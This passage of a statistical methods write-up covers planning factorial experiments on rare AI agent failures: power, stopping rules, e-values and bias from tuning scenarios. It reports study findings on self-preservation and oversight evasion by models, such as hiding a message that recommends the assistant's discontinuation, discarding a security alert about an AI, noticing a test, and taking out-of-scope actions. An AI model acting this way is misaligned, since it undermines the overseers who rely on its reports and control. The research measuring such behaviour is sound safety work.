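The uncertainty about the failure rate is usually much larger than the simulation error. With 7,000 independent samples, the power to detect a doubling is:

| True average failure rate | Expected failures | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 18 | 29% |
| 0.5% | 35 | 51% |
| 1% | 70 | 80% |
| 2% | 140 | 98% |
| 4% | 280 | almost 100% |

If the developer considers these five rates equally likely, the average power is 71%, not 80%. Power can't rise above 100%, so a higher failure rate than expected adds less power than a lower one takes away.

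*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for measuring which brands language models recommend, simulates power over a grid of assumed parameters and reports when each recommended number of queries is sufficient. It runs 200 simulated experiments per setting, so a power estimate of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. For the developer, a similar grid over failure rates and intraclass correlations would be more useful than a single power figure.

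A pilot can narrow the range, but not by much if it is small. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites 2018 advice to use at least 20 pilot runs to estimate the variance, and warns that a small pilot can understate it. An underestimate is likely when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 1%, 20 runs contain no failures 82% of the time, which makes the estimated variance zero. Even 100 runs contain none 37% of the time.

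A pilot with no failures is weak evidence of a lower failure rate. According to Kaur, 138 samples without a failure halve the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5%, and 458 cut them to a tenth. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, 520 samples without a failure multiply the odds by only 0.77.

The simulation can directly use the results of the developer's pilot, which had three failures in 300 samples. Combining them with the Jeffreys prior, a standard prior that favours no particular rate strongly, gives a beta distribution for the failure rate with parameters 3.5 and 297.5. If each simulated experiment draws its rate from this distribution, the average power with 7,000 samples is about 77%.

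That average is close to 80%, but the actual power could be far from it. There is a 46% chance that the true failure rate is below 1%, which would put the power below 80%, and an 11% chance that the power is about 50% or less. The developer needs about 15,000 samples for a 90% chance of at least 80% power. A pilot of 1,000 samples with ten failures would narrow the 95% interval for the failure rate to between 0.5% and 1.8%, which is still nearly a fourfold range.

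The pilot shouldn't change the smallest effect worth detecting. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) has a rule for this in its study plan, under which pilot data may set the amount of replication and quantities such as the variance, but can't widen the margins that come from the decision at stake. Without such a rule, a developer who finds the experiment too expensive could decide to care only about larger effects.

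### A clustered study planned by simulation

Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, used simulation to plan a two-by-two experiment. People and a language model rewrote true and false statements to fool a lie-detecting classifier. The researchers were most interested in the interaction between the type of attacker and the truth of the statement. The attacks were not independent, because several used the same statement and the statements were grouped by topic.

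Pfründer and colleagues fitted a multilevel model to a pilot of 386 attacks, then used its estimates to simulate 1,000 data sets for each sample size. When they kept the pilot's topics and statements, the power to detect the interaction was 0.76 with 304 attacks, 0.93 with 456 and 0.97 with 608. They also set the interaction to zero and confirmed that the false-positive rate was close to 5%.

Further simulations used smaller interactions because pilot studies can exaggerate effects. When the interaction was 75% of the pilot estimate, 608 attacks still gave at least 80% power. At 50%, reaching 80% power took 1,216 attacks, and at 25%, none of the sample sizes tested reached it.

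They aimed for 650 attacks, expecting to exclude about 10%. They collected 660 but excluded 24%, leaving 501. Many of the excluded attacks had model rewrites that were too short or human rewrites that changed the meaning. After the power analysis, they also tightened the significance level from 5% to 1%. By a normal approximation, this lowers the power with 456 attacks from 0.93 to about 0.81.

Neither change mattered, because the interaction was about 13 times its standard error, but the developer can't count on such a large effect. If crashed tools or incomplete logs made 24% of the 7,000 samples unusable, the power to detect a doubling would fall from 80% to about 69%, so the simulation should also account for unusable samples.

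## Stopping rules and staged experiments

The developer can keep sampling until a fixed number of failures has appeared, instead of fixing the number of samples. *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling* (2008) traces this method, inverse binomial sampling, to a 1945 paper by Haldane.

### Sampling until a fixed number of failures

Bisgaard and Gertsbakh (1997), in *2k-q Experiments with Binary Response Sampling Until a Fixed Number of Defects*, study full and fractional two-level designs in which each configuration runs until it has produced r failures. The response is the number of samples this takes, so safer configurations tend to run longer.

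If a configuration has failure rate p, the number of samples n needed to observe r failures has mean r/p and variance r(1 − p)/p². Its standard deviation divided by its mean is √((1 − p)/r), which is approximately 1/√r when failures are rare. A small relative error in n produces an error of about the same size in ln n, so the variance of ln n is about 1/r for every configuration with rare failures.

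On the log scale, a factor's main effect is the average of ln n over the N/2 configurations at one level minus the average over the other N/2. Each average has variance (1/r)/(N/2) = 2/(Nr), so their difference has variance 4/(Nr). Setting ln R, the log of the rate ratio, equal to 2.80 standard errors gives:

r = 7.85 × 4 / [N × (ln R)²]

For a doubling of the failure rate and 16 configurations, r is 4.1 failures per configuration. The base rate does not appear in the formula, so four or five failures per configuration are enough whether the agent fails in 1% or 0.01% of samples. Five is safer because the variance of ln n is closer to 1/(r − ½) when r is this small. With that correction, four failures give about 74% power and five give about 84%.

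The base rate still determines the cost. With r = 5 and one factor that doubles the failure rate, the expected numbers of samples are:

| Average failure rate | Per configuration, safer level | Per configuration, riskier level | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 375 | 188 | 4,500 |
| 1% | 750 | 375 | 9,000 |
| 0.5% | 1,500 | 750 | 18,000 |
| 0.1% | 7,500 | 3,750 | 90,000 |

This scheme saves no samples if the developer has guessed the failure rate correctly. With r at exactly 4.1, the expected total at a 1% failure rate is about 7,350, the same as the fixed-size plan needs according to the log-rate-ratio formula. The scheme does protect against a wrong guess. If the true average is 0.5%, a fixed plan of 7,000 samples has 51% power, while the stopping rule keeps its power and doubles the expected total. The total also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1,060 samples at a 1%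 failure rate and r = 5.

Mendo (2026), in *Efficient estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms*, gives a version for comparing two groups that guarantees a chosen precision for any pair of failure rates p₁ and p₂. The experimenter picks one of the two groups at random, takes a sample from it, and repeats this until a failure appears. That failure comes from the first group with probability p₁/(p₁ + p₂). The experimenter continues until the first group has produced r failures, then starts again and continues until the second group has produced r. The variance of the estimated log rate ratio is always below 1/(r − 5/4). The precision the developer needs requires r = 18, which takes about 8,100 samples on average at a 1% failure rate. That is about 10% more than the fixed-size plan would need if the developer knew the rates.

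### Configurations that almost never fail

A configuration that never fails would run forever under Bisgaard and Gertsbakh's scheme, and one that fails in 0.01% of samples would take 50,000 samples to produce five failures. Moderate effects can combine to cause this problem. If each of the seven factors doubles the failure rate and the average is still 1%, configuration 1, which has every factor at its safer level, fails in only 0.054% of samples. It would need about 9,300 of the experiment's roughly 21,500 samples to reach five failures.

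The developer therefore needs to cap the number of samples per configuration. With a cap of 1,500, each configuration stops at its fifth failure or its 1,500th sample, whichever comes first, and the experiment can't exceed 24,000 samples. A configuration with a failure rate of 0.67% reaches the cap about 3% of the time. One with a rate of 0.067% almost always reaches it, so the cap brings back some of the dependence on the base rate.

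A configuration that reaches the cap of 1,500 samples has produced fewer than r failures. If the developer records 1,500 as the number of samples needed for r failures, the safest configurations will look more dangerous than they are. Leaving these configurations out would discard the best evidence of what makes the agent safe.

Logistic regression can combine results from configurations that stopped because of their failures with results from those that reached the cap, because both enter the likelihood exactly as they would with a fixed sample size. If a capped configuration has no failures, the rule of three gives an upper confidence bound of 0.2% on its failure rate, and Firth's method keeps the coefficients finite if separation occurs.

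The stopping rule affects the p-values and some estimates. Heimann et al. (2014), in *Inference in Clinical Trials with Small Event Rates under Inverse Sampling*, point out that the sample size becomes a random variable, which changes the distributions behind the usual tests. The simple estimate r/n is also too high on average, by about 25% when r = 5, because sampling always ends on a failure. The estimate (r − 1)/(n − 1) removes this bias. The developer should include the stopping rule and the cap when simulating the plan.

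Stopping each configuration separately also has practical drawbacks. Safe configurations run longest, so if the model behind the agent changes late in the experiment, the change mainly affects them. Configurations also need different numbers of prompts, which rules out the paired plan. And if the judge's false alarms count as failures, five of them can stop a safe configuration, so reviewers have to confirm each failure before it counts.

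To estimate main effects, it seems better to set one failure target for the whole experiment. The developer runs rounds of one sample in each of the 16 configurations and stops when the total reaches 74 failures. The exact test remains valid under this rule, and the power to detect a doubling is about 80% whatever the base rate.

Equal sampling also needs fewer samples when failure rates differ widely. In the example where all seven factors double the rate, it reaches 80% power with about 9,200 samples if the main-effects model is right, while stopping each configuration at four failures takes about 17,200. Setting a separate failure target for each configuration is worth the extra samples when the developer wants a usable estimate for every configuration.

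### Testing while the data accumulate

A stopping rule based on the total number of failures doesn't depend on which factor settings they occur under. It is much riskier to test a factor repeatedly as data arrive and stop as soon as the result is significant, because the estimate fluctuates by chance and each look gives it another opportunity to cross the threshold. For a factor with no effect and a two-sided 5% test, the chance of at least one significant result is about 8% with two equally spaced looks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 25% with twenty. If the developer looks ten times at seven such factors, the chance that at least one appears significant is about 78%.

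*E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulated a trial with a success rate of 30% in both groups and twenty looks at the data. Repeated testing with an intended false-positive rate of 2.5% gave an actual rate of 13–15%. A Bayesian rule that stopped when the posterior probability of a benefit exceeded 97.5% had a false-positive rate of about 13.5%.

Group-sequential designs keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by using a higher significance threshold than a single test would. Pocock's design uses the same threshold at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's starts with a very high threshold and lowers it almost to the usual 1.96 by the last look. Both require the number of looks to be planned in advance. Alpha-spending functions, which set how much of the 5% can be used by each stage, allow the schedule of looks to change.

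The table applies these rules to the developer's experiment, with five looks and 80% power to detect a doubling. The last row is for e-values (explained below), with a look after every failure.

| Rule | Threshold | Maximum samples | Average samples if the factor doubles the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at the end | 1.96 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | 4.56, 3.23, 2.63, 2.28, 2.04 | 7,200 | 5,700 |
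| Pocock | 2.41 at every look | 8,600 | 5,600 |
| E-value | 40 at all times | 9,600 | 5,800 |

The O'Brien–Fleming rule would add at most 200 samples, but the developer could never stop at the first look. That look would come after about 14 failures, and even if all 14 occurred at one level, the estimate would be only 3.7 standard errors from zero, which is below the rule's threshold for stopping.

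A factorial experiment also benefits less from early stopping than a trial of a single treatment. The seven factors share their samples, so if operator instruction reaches its threshold after 4,000 samples, the other six still need the remaining 3,000. Stopping early saves those 3,000 samples only if the developer cares mainly about one factor, or if the failures themselves are harmful.

### Evidence as a bettor's winnings

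E-values work without the schedule and normal approximation that group-sequential rules rely on. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null is true. Formally, it is a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null. If the bettor starts with $1 and the null is true, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%, by Ville's inequality. The experimenter can therefore check the results after every sample and stop at any time.

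Sokolova and Sokolov compare two groups by taking one sample from each and multiplying the bettor's wealth by 1 + λD. D is 1 if only the first group's sample has the outcome, −1 if only the second's does, and 0 if the results agree. The bettor chooses λ, the fraction of wealth to stake, before seeing the results. Most of the developer's pairs contain two passes and leave the wealth unchanged, and all the evidence comes from pairs with exactly one failure.

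If the factor doubles the failure rate, the best stake is about one third of the current wealth. Each failure at the riskier level then multiplies the wealth by 4/3, and each failure at the safer level multiplies it by 2/3. These multipliers are likelihood ratios, because a failure has a two-thirds chance of falling at the riskier level if the factor doubles the rate and a one-half chance if it has no effect. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that betting with likelihood ratios is equivalent to Wald's sequential probability ratio test without its boundary for accepting the null.

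A two-sided 5% test uses two bets, one in each direction, and each must reach $40. If the factor doubles the failure rate, the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of 0.057 per failure, so reaching $40 takes about 65 failures. With a limit of 7,000 samples, the power is only about 65%, and raising it to 80% requires the 9,600 samples in the table. In the factorial design, the developer can draw a mirror-image pair of configurations at random for each step, so that the effects of the other six factors balance out on average.

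The choice of stake strongly affects how many failures are needed. If the true rate ratio is 1.5, a stake chosen for a ratio of 2 needs about 350 failures to reach $40, while the best stake needs about 180. If the true ratio is 1.25, wealth tends to shrink with the stake chosen for a ratio of 2, even though the factor is harmful.

Sokolova and Sokolov recommend group-sequential methods when the schedule is fixed. In their simulated trial, which compared success rates of 30% and 45%, an O'Brien–Fleming-type rule had 86.1% power and the e-value rule had 72.3%. Under continuous monitoring, the e-value rule had more power. E-values also suit rare failures because their guarantee holds exactly for any sample size, including at early looks with a handful of failures. They seem most useful to a developer who has to monitor the agent continuously or doesn't know how long the experiment will run.

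### An e-value experiment on prompts

In *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments*, Yu, Zhao and Zhu (2026) applied e-values to a factorial experiment on a language model. They asked DeepSeek's model to prove that the sample mean is the best unbiased estimator of a normal mean. They varied the prompt in four ways: whether the description of the model's role came before or after the problem, whether it was precise or vague, whether the prompt included formulas, and whether the prompt was long or short. They ran all 16 combinations in each of eight batches, for 128 responses.

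A fixed rubric gave each response up to six points, one for each part of the proof, and subtracted one point per thousand tokens. The null hypothesis was that role position and formulas had a combined effect of at least 0.5, so rejecting it meant concluding that the effects were too small to matter. The e-value passed the threshold of 20 after the fourth batch, reaching 23, so the experiment could stop after 64 responses. Three competing procedures used the whole budget without reaching a conclusion.

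The full data support the decision, with a combined effect of 0.29, but "too small to matter" is generous. Yu and colleagues equate the limit of 0.5 with about half a rubric point. However, they code the two levels as −1 and +1, so the difference between levels is twice the coefficient. The limit therefore allows a difference of up to one point, and including formulas raised the score by about 0.57 points.

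The experiment measured a score, so every response carried some information, and the e-value assumes normally distributed errors. With binary failures at a rate of 1%, 64 samples contain no failures 53% of the time, so the developer can't expect to stop nearly as early.

The batch layout does carry over. Each batch contains every combination once, so the comparisons are balanced whenever the experiment stops. Yu and colleagues mention that seven factors need only 16 runs per batch for this balance, the same number as the developer's fraction.

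The reversed null also suits safety testing, because the error it controls is wrongly declaring a harmful factor harmless. To test whether filler text at least doubles the failure rate, the developer can bet that it has no effect. Each failure without filler text multiplies the wealth by 3/2, and each failure with it by 3/4. If filler text is harmless, reaching $20 takes about 51 failures on average, or about 5,100 samples at a 1% failure rate.

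### Dropping factors between stages

Engineers often screen many factors with a small experiment, drop those that appear inactive and study the rest in a second experiment. But they can't distinguish a real effect from no effect with a small first experiment, so they may drop factors that matter.

Suppose the developer spends a quarter of the 7,000 samples on a first stage and keeps only the significant factors. The first stage yields about 18 failures, so a factor that doubles the failure rate has a 29% chance of being significant. The developer would drop it 71% of the time, and would keep all three of three such factors only about 2% of the time. A looser criterion loses fewer of them:

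| First-stage samples | Dropped if p > 0.05 | Dropped if p > 0.2 | Dropped if p > 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,750 | 71% | 45% | 21% |
| 3,500 | 49% | 24% | 9% |
| 7,000 | 20% | 6% | 2% |

A factor dropped after the first stage can't be detected in the second. With 1,750 samples in the first stage, 5,250 in the second and a 5% criterion in both, the overall chance of detecting a doubling is about 20%, compared with 80% for a single experiment of 7,000. Pooling the data from both stages for the final test raises the chance only to about 27%.

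Dropping factors also saves hardly any samples, since testing four factors takes as many samples as testing seven, but it reduces the number of configurations the developer needs. With four factors left, 16 configurations make a full factorial, in which no interactions are aliased. A second stage is therefore most useful for separating aliased effects, as in Box and Hunter's filtration example, where the staff kept all seven factors.

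If building configurations is expensive enough to justify dropping factors, the developer should use a loose criterion, such as dropping only those with p > 0.5, and keep any factor that would be dangerous to miss. First-stage estimates for the remaining factors tend to be exaggerated, so the final estimates should come from the second stage. E-values are a valid way to combine the evidence from both stages. According to Sokolova and Sokolov, if successive experiments test the same null hypothesis, the product of their e-values is also an e-value, even if the first result determined the design of the next experiment. A factor with an e-value of 5 in the first stage and 8 in the second would have a combined e-value of 40.

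### Choosing each configuration from earlier results

Adaptive Bayesian screening chooses each new configuration using all the results so far. It keeps a probability that each factor is active instead of dropping factors permanently. Lejeune Herman, Strouwen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening*, trained a neural network on simulated experiments to choose configurations quickly. After the last run, a separate calculation gives the probability that each factor is active and an interval for its effect.

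Simulations based on published experiments compared the adaptive method with a fixed design optimised under the same Bayesian model. Each was scored by F1, which combines the share of active factors found with the share of selected factors that are active, and equals 1 for a perfect result. With 15 factors and only four runs, the adaptive method scored 0.16 and the fixed design 0.03. With ten or more runs the difference disappeared, and at 16 runs the scores were 0.78 and 0.80. In another test with 16 runs, the adaptive method scored higher only with at least 18 factors.

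A method that dropped factors in stages did best with four runs, at 0.29, but levelled off near 0.50 from 12 runs onward, which fits the warning about dropping factors early.

The developer has seven factors and can test 16 configurations, so these results suggest little benefit from adaptive selection. The method also makes the strong assumptions that few factors matter and that an interaction can be active only if both of its factors have main effects. The second assumption would rule out a factor whose effect reverses completely between two settings of another factor, leaving no average effect. Even in simulations that satisfied the assumptions, the 95% intervals contained the true value for only about 75% of the active interactions.

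The most serious mismatch is that the method treats the response as a normally distributed measurement. In the 15-factor benchmark, a typical active effect was twice the noise in a single run. For a doubling around a 1% failure rate to stand out that clearly, each run would have to average about 3,600 samples from the same configuration. A version for individual pass/fail samples would need a logistic model, and the exact formula that makes the network practical to train would no longer apply.

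## Making failures more frequent without biasing the comparison

Stopping rules change when an experiment ends, but each failure still takes about 100 samples to find. The developer could instead rewrite the tasks so that the agent fails more often. If this raised the average failure rate from 1% to 20% and a factor still doubled the odds of failure, the experiment would compare rates of about 14.6% and 25.4%. It would then need about 420 samples instead of 7,000.

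The rewriting reduces the required sample size only if it doesn't favour one level of a factor and the effect measured at a 20% failure rate also holds at 1%. Both conditions were a concern in a very large factorial experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

### Twelve factors and 628,653 samples

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) used 11 test environments to study "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions a model takes on its own that violate norms or human intentions. In one environment, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can hide a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. In another, a spam filter can discard a security alert about an AI system. A judge model labelled each sample using a written description of the unsanctioned behaviour.

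They tested 23 language models and varied 12 factors. Six are "strategic", meaning that they should matter to a model that acts in pursuit of goals:

| Strategic factor | Levels | Non-strategic factor | Levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal instruction | 2 | Instruction against misaligned action | 5 |
| Goal conflict with humans | 2 | Instruction on acting independently | 5 |
| Threat to the AI | 3 | Instruction on how to reason | 6 |
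| Human oversight of actions | 2 | Amount of filler content | 2 |
| Whether the action would work | 2 | Date of the scenario | 8 |
| Privacy of the model's reasoning | 8 | Name of the tag around the reasoning | 8 |

These levels allow about 7.4 million configurations, far more than anyone could run. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore drew each factor's level at random for every sample, independently of the other factors. Unlike a fractional design, random draws do not completely alias any two effects. In 2,500 samples, two factors would typically have a chance correlation of only about 0.02.

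The researchers drew the levels with unequal probability, including goal conflict in 75% of samples and a goal instruction in 89%, because they expected more unsanctioned behaviour under those conditions. Uneven draws reduce precision, so a factor with an 89:11 split needs about 2.6 times as many samples as one with an even split for the same precision.

The analysis was a Bayesian logistic regression with a separate intercept for each pair of model and environment. Each level's effect had a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1. For a two-level factor, this puts 95% of the prior probability on odds ratios between 1/16 and 16.

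### What 2,500 samples per pair can detect

The 23 models and 11 environments form 253 pairs, with 2,485 samples each on average. The smallest pair had 122 samples and the largest 9,844, because the team put more samples where it expected them to reduce uncertainty most. The table shows the smallest odds ratio that an average pair can detect with 80% power:

| Average failure rate | Expected failures | Levels split evenly | Levels split 75:25 |
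|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 522 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 248 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 124 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 1% | 25 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 0.2% | 5 | none | none |

The judge found unsanctioned behaviour in 21% of all samples, but the rate varied widely between pairs. There were no failures in 74 pairs, and the rate was below 1% in another 28, so about 40% of the pairs could not reliably detect even a tripling of the odds. At the other extreme, Llama 3.3 70B failed in 7,107 of 7,118 samples in one environment, which is no more informative than 11 failures in the same number of samples. Overall, the samples carry about half the information they would if every pair had failed 21% of the time.

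Effects are even harder to detect for factors with many levels. Each of the three instructions against unwanted or misaligned action appeared in only 5% of samples, or about 124 per pair. Even at a 21% failure rate, the effect of such an instruction is detectable in an average pair only if the instruction roughly halves the odds of failure compared with neutral wording.

Järviniemi and colleagues pooled the data across environments, and for some questions across models too. Pooling makes the estimates much more precise, but it assumes that each factor has the same odds ratio in every environment.

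### Goal conflict and the other effects

Four factors had the largest effects: goal instructions, goal conflict, instructions against misaligned action, and instructions on acting independently. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary for general readers, reports that goal instructions and goal conflict each had an effect of roughly a factor of 1.5, depending on how capable the models are. The paper plots 95% intervals for these effects but doesn't list the numbers. Judging by the sample counts, sampling error for a group of about six models is roughly 6% either way, so an estimate of 1.5 would have an interval of about 1.4 to 1.6.

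That interval is too narrow for conclusions about new environments, because the 11 environments are also clusters, built from only six basic scenarios. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that a better model would let each environment have its own effect, but say that such a model would need many more environments to give precise results.

Järviniemi and colleagues compared strategic and non-strategic factors by how much each group improved the model's log-likelihood. Suppose the strategic factors improve it by 60 on their own, the non-strategic factors by 50, and all 12 together by 100. The strategic factors then add 60 if they enter the model first and 50 if they enter second. The average is 55, so their share of the total improvement is 55%. In the study, the strategic share was slightly over half overall and between 30% and 70% for most models. This result excludes six of the 23 models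 because their data were too weak to outweigh the prior. Järviniemi and colleagues are unsure whether half is a high or a low share, and UK AISI notes that other factors might have given a different split.

The strategic share showed no clear trend as models became more capable. More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of this came from one environment, in which a user asks an assistant to email a colleague opposing a purchase of computer chips. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to send the email in 1,326 of 2,498 samples, and practically never without goal conflict, so its failure rate with goal conflict must have been about 71%. But in many of these "failures", the model had asked the user to confirm the request first.

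When Järviniemi and colleagues removed this environment and three others where the behaviour might be innocent, the effects of goal instructions and goal conflict became much smaller for the more capable half of the models. They consider their findings on trends and on differences between models inconclusive. Some models also detected the test. In 30% of the transcripts checked, Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning included the possibility that the scenario was artificial.

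Human oversight had a small effect whose direction varied between models and environments, so detecting an effect of stated oversight (factor E) may take a larger experiment than detecting an effect of operator instruction. Filler content increased unsanctioned behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's. In some environments the filler was extra work, such as six false alarms to review instead of two, so it differed somewhat from pages of irrelevant text. Still, the developer shouldn't assume that an effect of filler text (factor G) means the experiment is faulty.

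### How tuning a scenario can create an effect

The 21% failure rate came from environments that Järviniemi and colleagues had revised until unsanctioned behaviour appeared. The first versions typically produced none. Some environments needed only a couple of changes, while others took around a dozen attempts or substantial rewriting.

This kind of tuning risks circular analysis, where the same data are used to choose what to test and then to test it. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They selected the points in the scan that responded more to A than to D, then compared A with B in the same data. The true difference was zero, but the test was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations. The selection had favoured points where noise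 raised the response to A.

The developer could make the same mistake with goal conflict. Suppose goal conflict has no effect on the failure rate, and the developer writes 12 versions of a task, each with a true failure rate of 1%. The developer runs each version 500 times with goal conflict present and keeps the one with the most failures. On average, that version will have about 8.9 failures by chance, a rate of 1.8%. The developer then removes the goal conflict and runs the same version another 500 times, which should produce about five failures. Goal conflict appears to raise the failure rate by a factor of 1.8.

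The fall from 8.9 to 5 is regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly luck, and the luck doesn't repeat. The less reliable the first measurement, the further the result falls back. If the versions' true failure rates vary around 1% with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, and the developer runs each version only 100 times, sampling noise adds a standard deviation of about 1 point, and only about a fifth of any apparent excess is real. A version that fails three times in 100 will probably fail in about 1.4% of further samples. *Regressive research*, a paper on experiments about unconscious mental processes, describes the extreme case, in which researchers select participants with a test no better than a coin toss and all of the apparent difference disappears.

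Testing on new data corrects this error. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, recommend selecting with one part of the data and testing the prediction with another. In the example, the developer would discard the 6,000 tuning samples and rerun the chosen version at both levels. Each level should then produce about five failures, and the false effect disappears.

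New data do not correct a second kind of bias. A rewrite can make the agent fail more often at one level of a factor but not at the other. If the developer tunes only with goal conflict present, the tuning favours rewrites that raise the failure rate in that condition. This creates a real effect of goal conflict in the final scenario, which will persist however many new samples the developer collects.

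### Tuning on random configurations

To avoid biasing the comparison, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each change on randomly drawn configurations instead of the one most likely to produce failures, and looked for changes that raised the average failure rate. They also chose the models for these trials at random, so that the environments would not be tuned to a single model.

A simplified example shows how well the first precaution works. Suppose a rewrite has a 10% chance of raising the failure rate from 1% to 8% when goal conflict is present, and separately a 10% chance of doing so when it is absent. Across all rewrites, goal conflict has no effect on average. The last two columns show the average failure rate the developer would see during tuning, depending on how often goal conflict is present:

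| The rewrite works | Share of rewrites | Rate with conflict | Rate without | Average, 50:50 draws | Average, 75:25 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only with conflict | 9% | 8% | 1% | 4.5% | 6.25% |
| Only without conflict | 9% | 1% | 8% | 4.5% | 2.75% |
| In both conditions | 1% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| In neither | 81% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If the developer draws the levels equally and accepts any rewrite that brings the average failure rate above 4%, rewrites that favour one condition are as likely to be accepted as those that favour the other. A single scenario can still favour one condition, but the comparison is unbiased on average.

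With the 75:25 draws that Järviniemi and colleagues used, the same rule accepts rewrites that work only with goal conflict and rejects those that work only without it. The accepted scenarios fail on average 8% of the time with goal conflict and 1.7% without, the same rates as if the developer had tuned with goal conflict always present.

Järviniemi and colleagues recognise this problem and expect it to make failures look too rare at the levels they drew less often, but they consider their procedure fair enough that this isn't a major limitation. The example is extreme, since most real rewrites probably raise the failure rate at both levels. However, for all four factors with the largest effects, the riskier levels were drawn more often, so their odds ratios are more likely to be too high than too low. Uneven draws can't fully explain these large effects, because human oversight also had a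 75:25 split and its effect was small.

The developer can avoid most of this bias by tuning on all 16 configurations equally. Clinical researchers use a similar idea in crossover trials, where every patient receives both treatments. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, a paper on pain treatment trials, notes that regression to the mean should then affect both treatments about equally.

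Balanced tuning also keeps noise from biasing the comparison when a factor has no effect in any version and the samples are independent. Each failure is then equally likely to come from either level, so choosing a version for its total number of failures doesn't favor one level. Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that selection and test are not always independent, even when the selection uses the sum of two conditions and the test uses their difference. It is therefore safer to discard the tuning data and to tune several unrelated scenarios instead of one.

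### From a 20% failure rate to a 1% failure rate

Suppose the developer has tuned the scenarios fairly and found that a silent operator instruction doubles the odds of failure compared with a forbidding one, at an average failure rate of 20%. If the odds ratio is the same in ordinary use, a failure rate of 0.67% there with the forbidding instruction implies about 1.33% with the silent one. The difference in rates does not carry over in this way, because it is 10.8 percentage points in the tuned scenarios, more than ten times the overall failure rate in ordinary use.

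Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios partly for this reason, since they treat a rise from 1% to 2% as about the same size as one from 33% to 50%. That makes effects easier to compare, but it doesn't show that a factor will have the same odds ratio in both settings. The answer depends on how the factor causes failures:

| How the factor acts | Odds ratio at 20% | Odds ratio at 1% |
|---|---|---|
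| Multiplies the odds of failure everywhere | 2 | 2 |
| Shifts a normally distributed tendency to fail | 2 | 2.9 |
| Affects only the original cause of failure | 1.03 | 2 |
| Affects only a new cause added by the rewrite | 2 | 1 |

The second row assumes that every sample has a hidden tendency to fail, that these tendencies are normally distributed, and that a sample fails when its tendency passes a threshold. It also assumes that the factor raises every tendency by the same amount. An odds ratio of 2 at a 20% failure rate then becomes 2.9 at 1% and 4.8 at 0.01%. If the tendencies followed a logistic distribution instead, the odds ratio would stay at 2. The two distributions look almost identical near a failure rate of 20%, so data from the tuned scenarios can't show which is right.

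In the third row, the rewrite adds a confusing instruction that makes 20% of samples fail whatever the factor's level. The factor still doubles the original failures, but the new failures make that increase harder to detect, as a judge's false alarms do. An experiment on these scenarios would probably miss a factor that matters in ordinary use.

The last row shows the opposite mistake. The rewrite might add a deadline that makes the agent more likely to skip a confirmation step, and the silent instruction might matter only when there is a deadline. The developer would then report a hazard that ordinary tasks don't have.

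The UK AISI data contain signs that odds ratios vary. Filler content had opposite effects in different model families. The chip-purchase environment and the message-sorting environments are similar in theme and structure, but the strategic factors' share of the explained behaviour differed greatly between them. Järviniemi and colleagues also reran a sample of configurations until each had 30 results, to see how much of the predictable variation their logistic model explained. Even with environment-specific details added, it explained about half on average, so interactions and features outside the model must account for the rest.

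The direction of an effect seems to carry over better than its size, at least for the goal factors. When a goal instruction or goal conflict had a significant effect in a particular model and environment, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. But all of those environments had been through the same kind of tuning, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary use.

The developer can test whether an odds ratio is constant by building scenarios with different failure rates, but the test is not very sensitive. With 3,500 samples at an average failure rate of 20% and another 3,500 at 2%, it can reliably detect only about a twofold difference between the two odds ratios, which is just enough to distinguish an effect that persists from one that disappears. *methodology for inferring propensities of llms*, a personal post by a member of the UK AISI team, proposes a broader test that judges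 a statistical model by how well it predicts behaviour in environments it was not fitted to. For the developer, the most useful environment to leave out of the fitting is one with ordinary tasks and no tuning.

Some realistic settings already produce enough failures. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that UK AISI reviewed 122 runs of routine cybersecurity tests on seven models and found out-of-scope actions in 10 runs (8%), with 19 such actions in total. UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access and left out misuse filters, but nobody had rewritten the tasks until failures appeared. At an average rate of 8%, detecting a doubling of the odds takes about 900 samples. The developer could also switch to a model that fails more often. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations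 more often than earlier OpenAI models. However, a factor's effect on one model may not apply to another, as the results for filler content show.

Tuned scenarios are probably most useful for screening. The developer could run a first experiment with about 420 samples at a 20% failure rate, then test the strongest factors on ordinary tasks with the full 7,000 samples. A factor that shows no effect in the tuned scenarios should remain a candidate if there is good reason to think it matters, because the tuning may be masking its effect, as in the third row of the table.

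### Grading severity instead of counting failures

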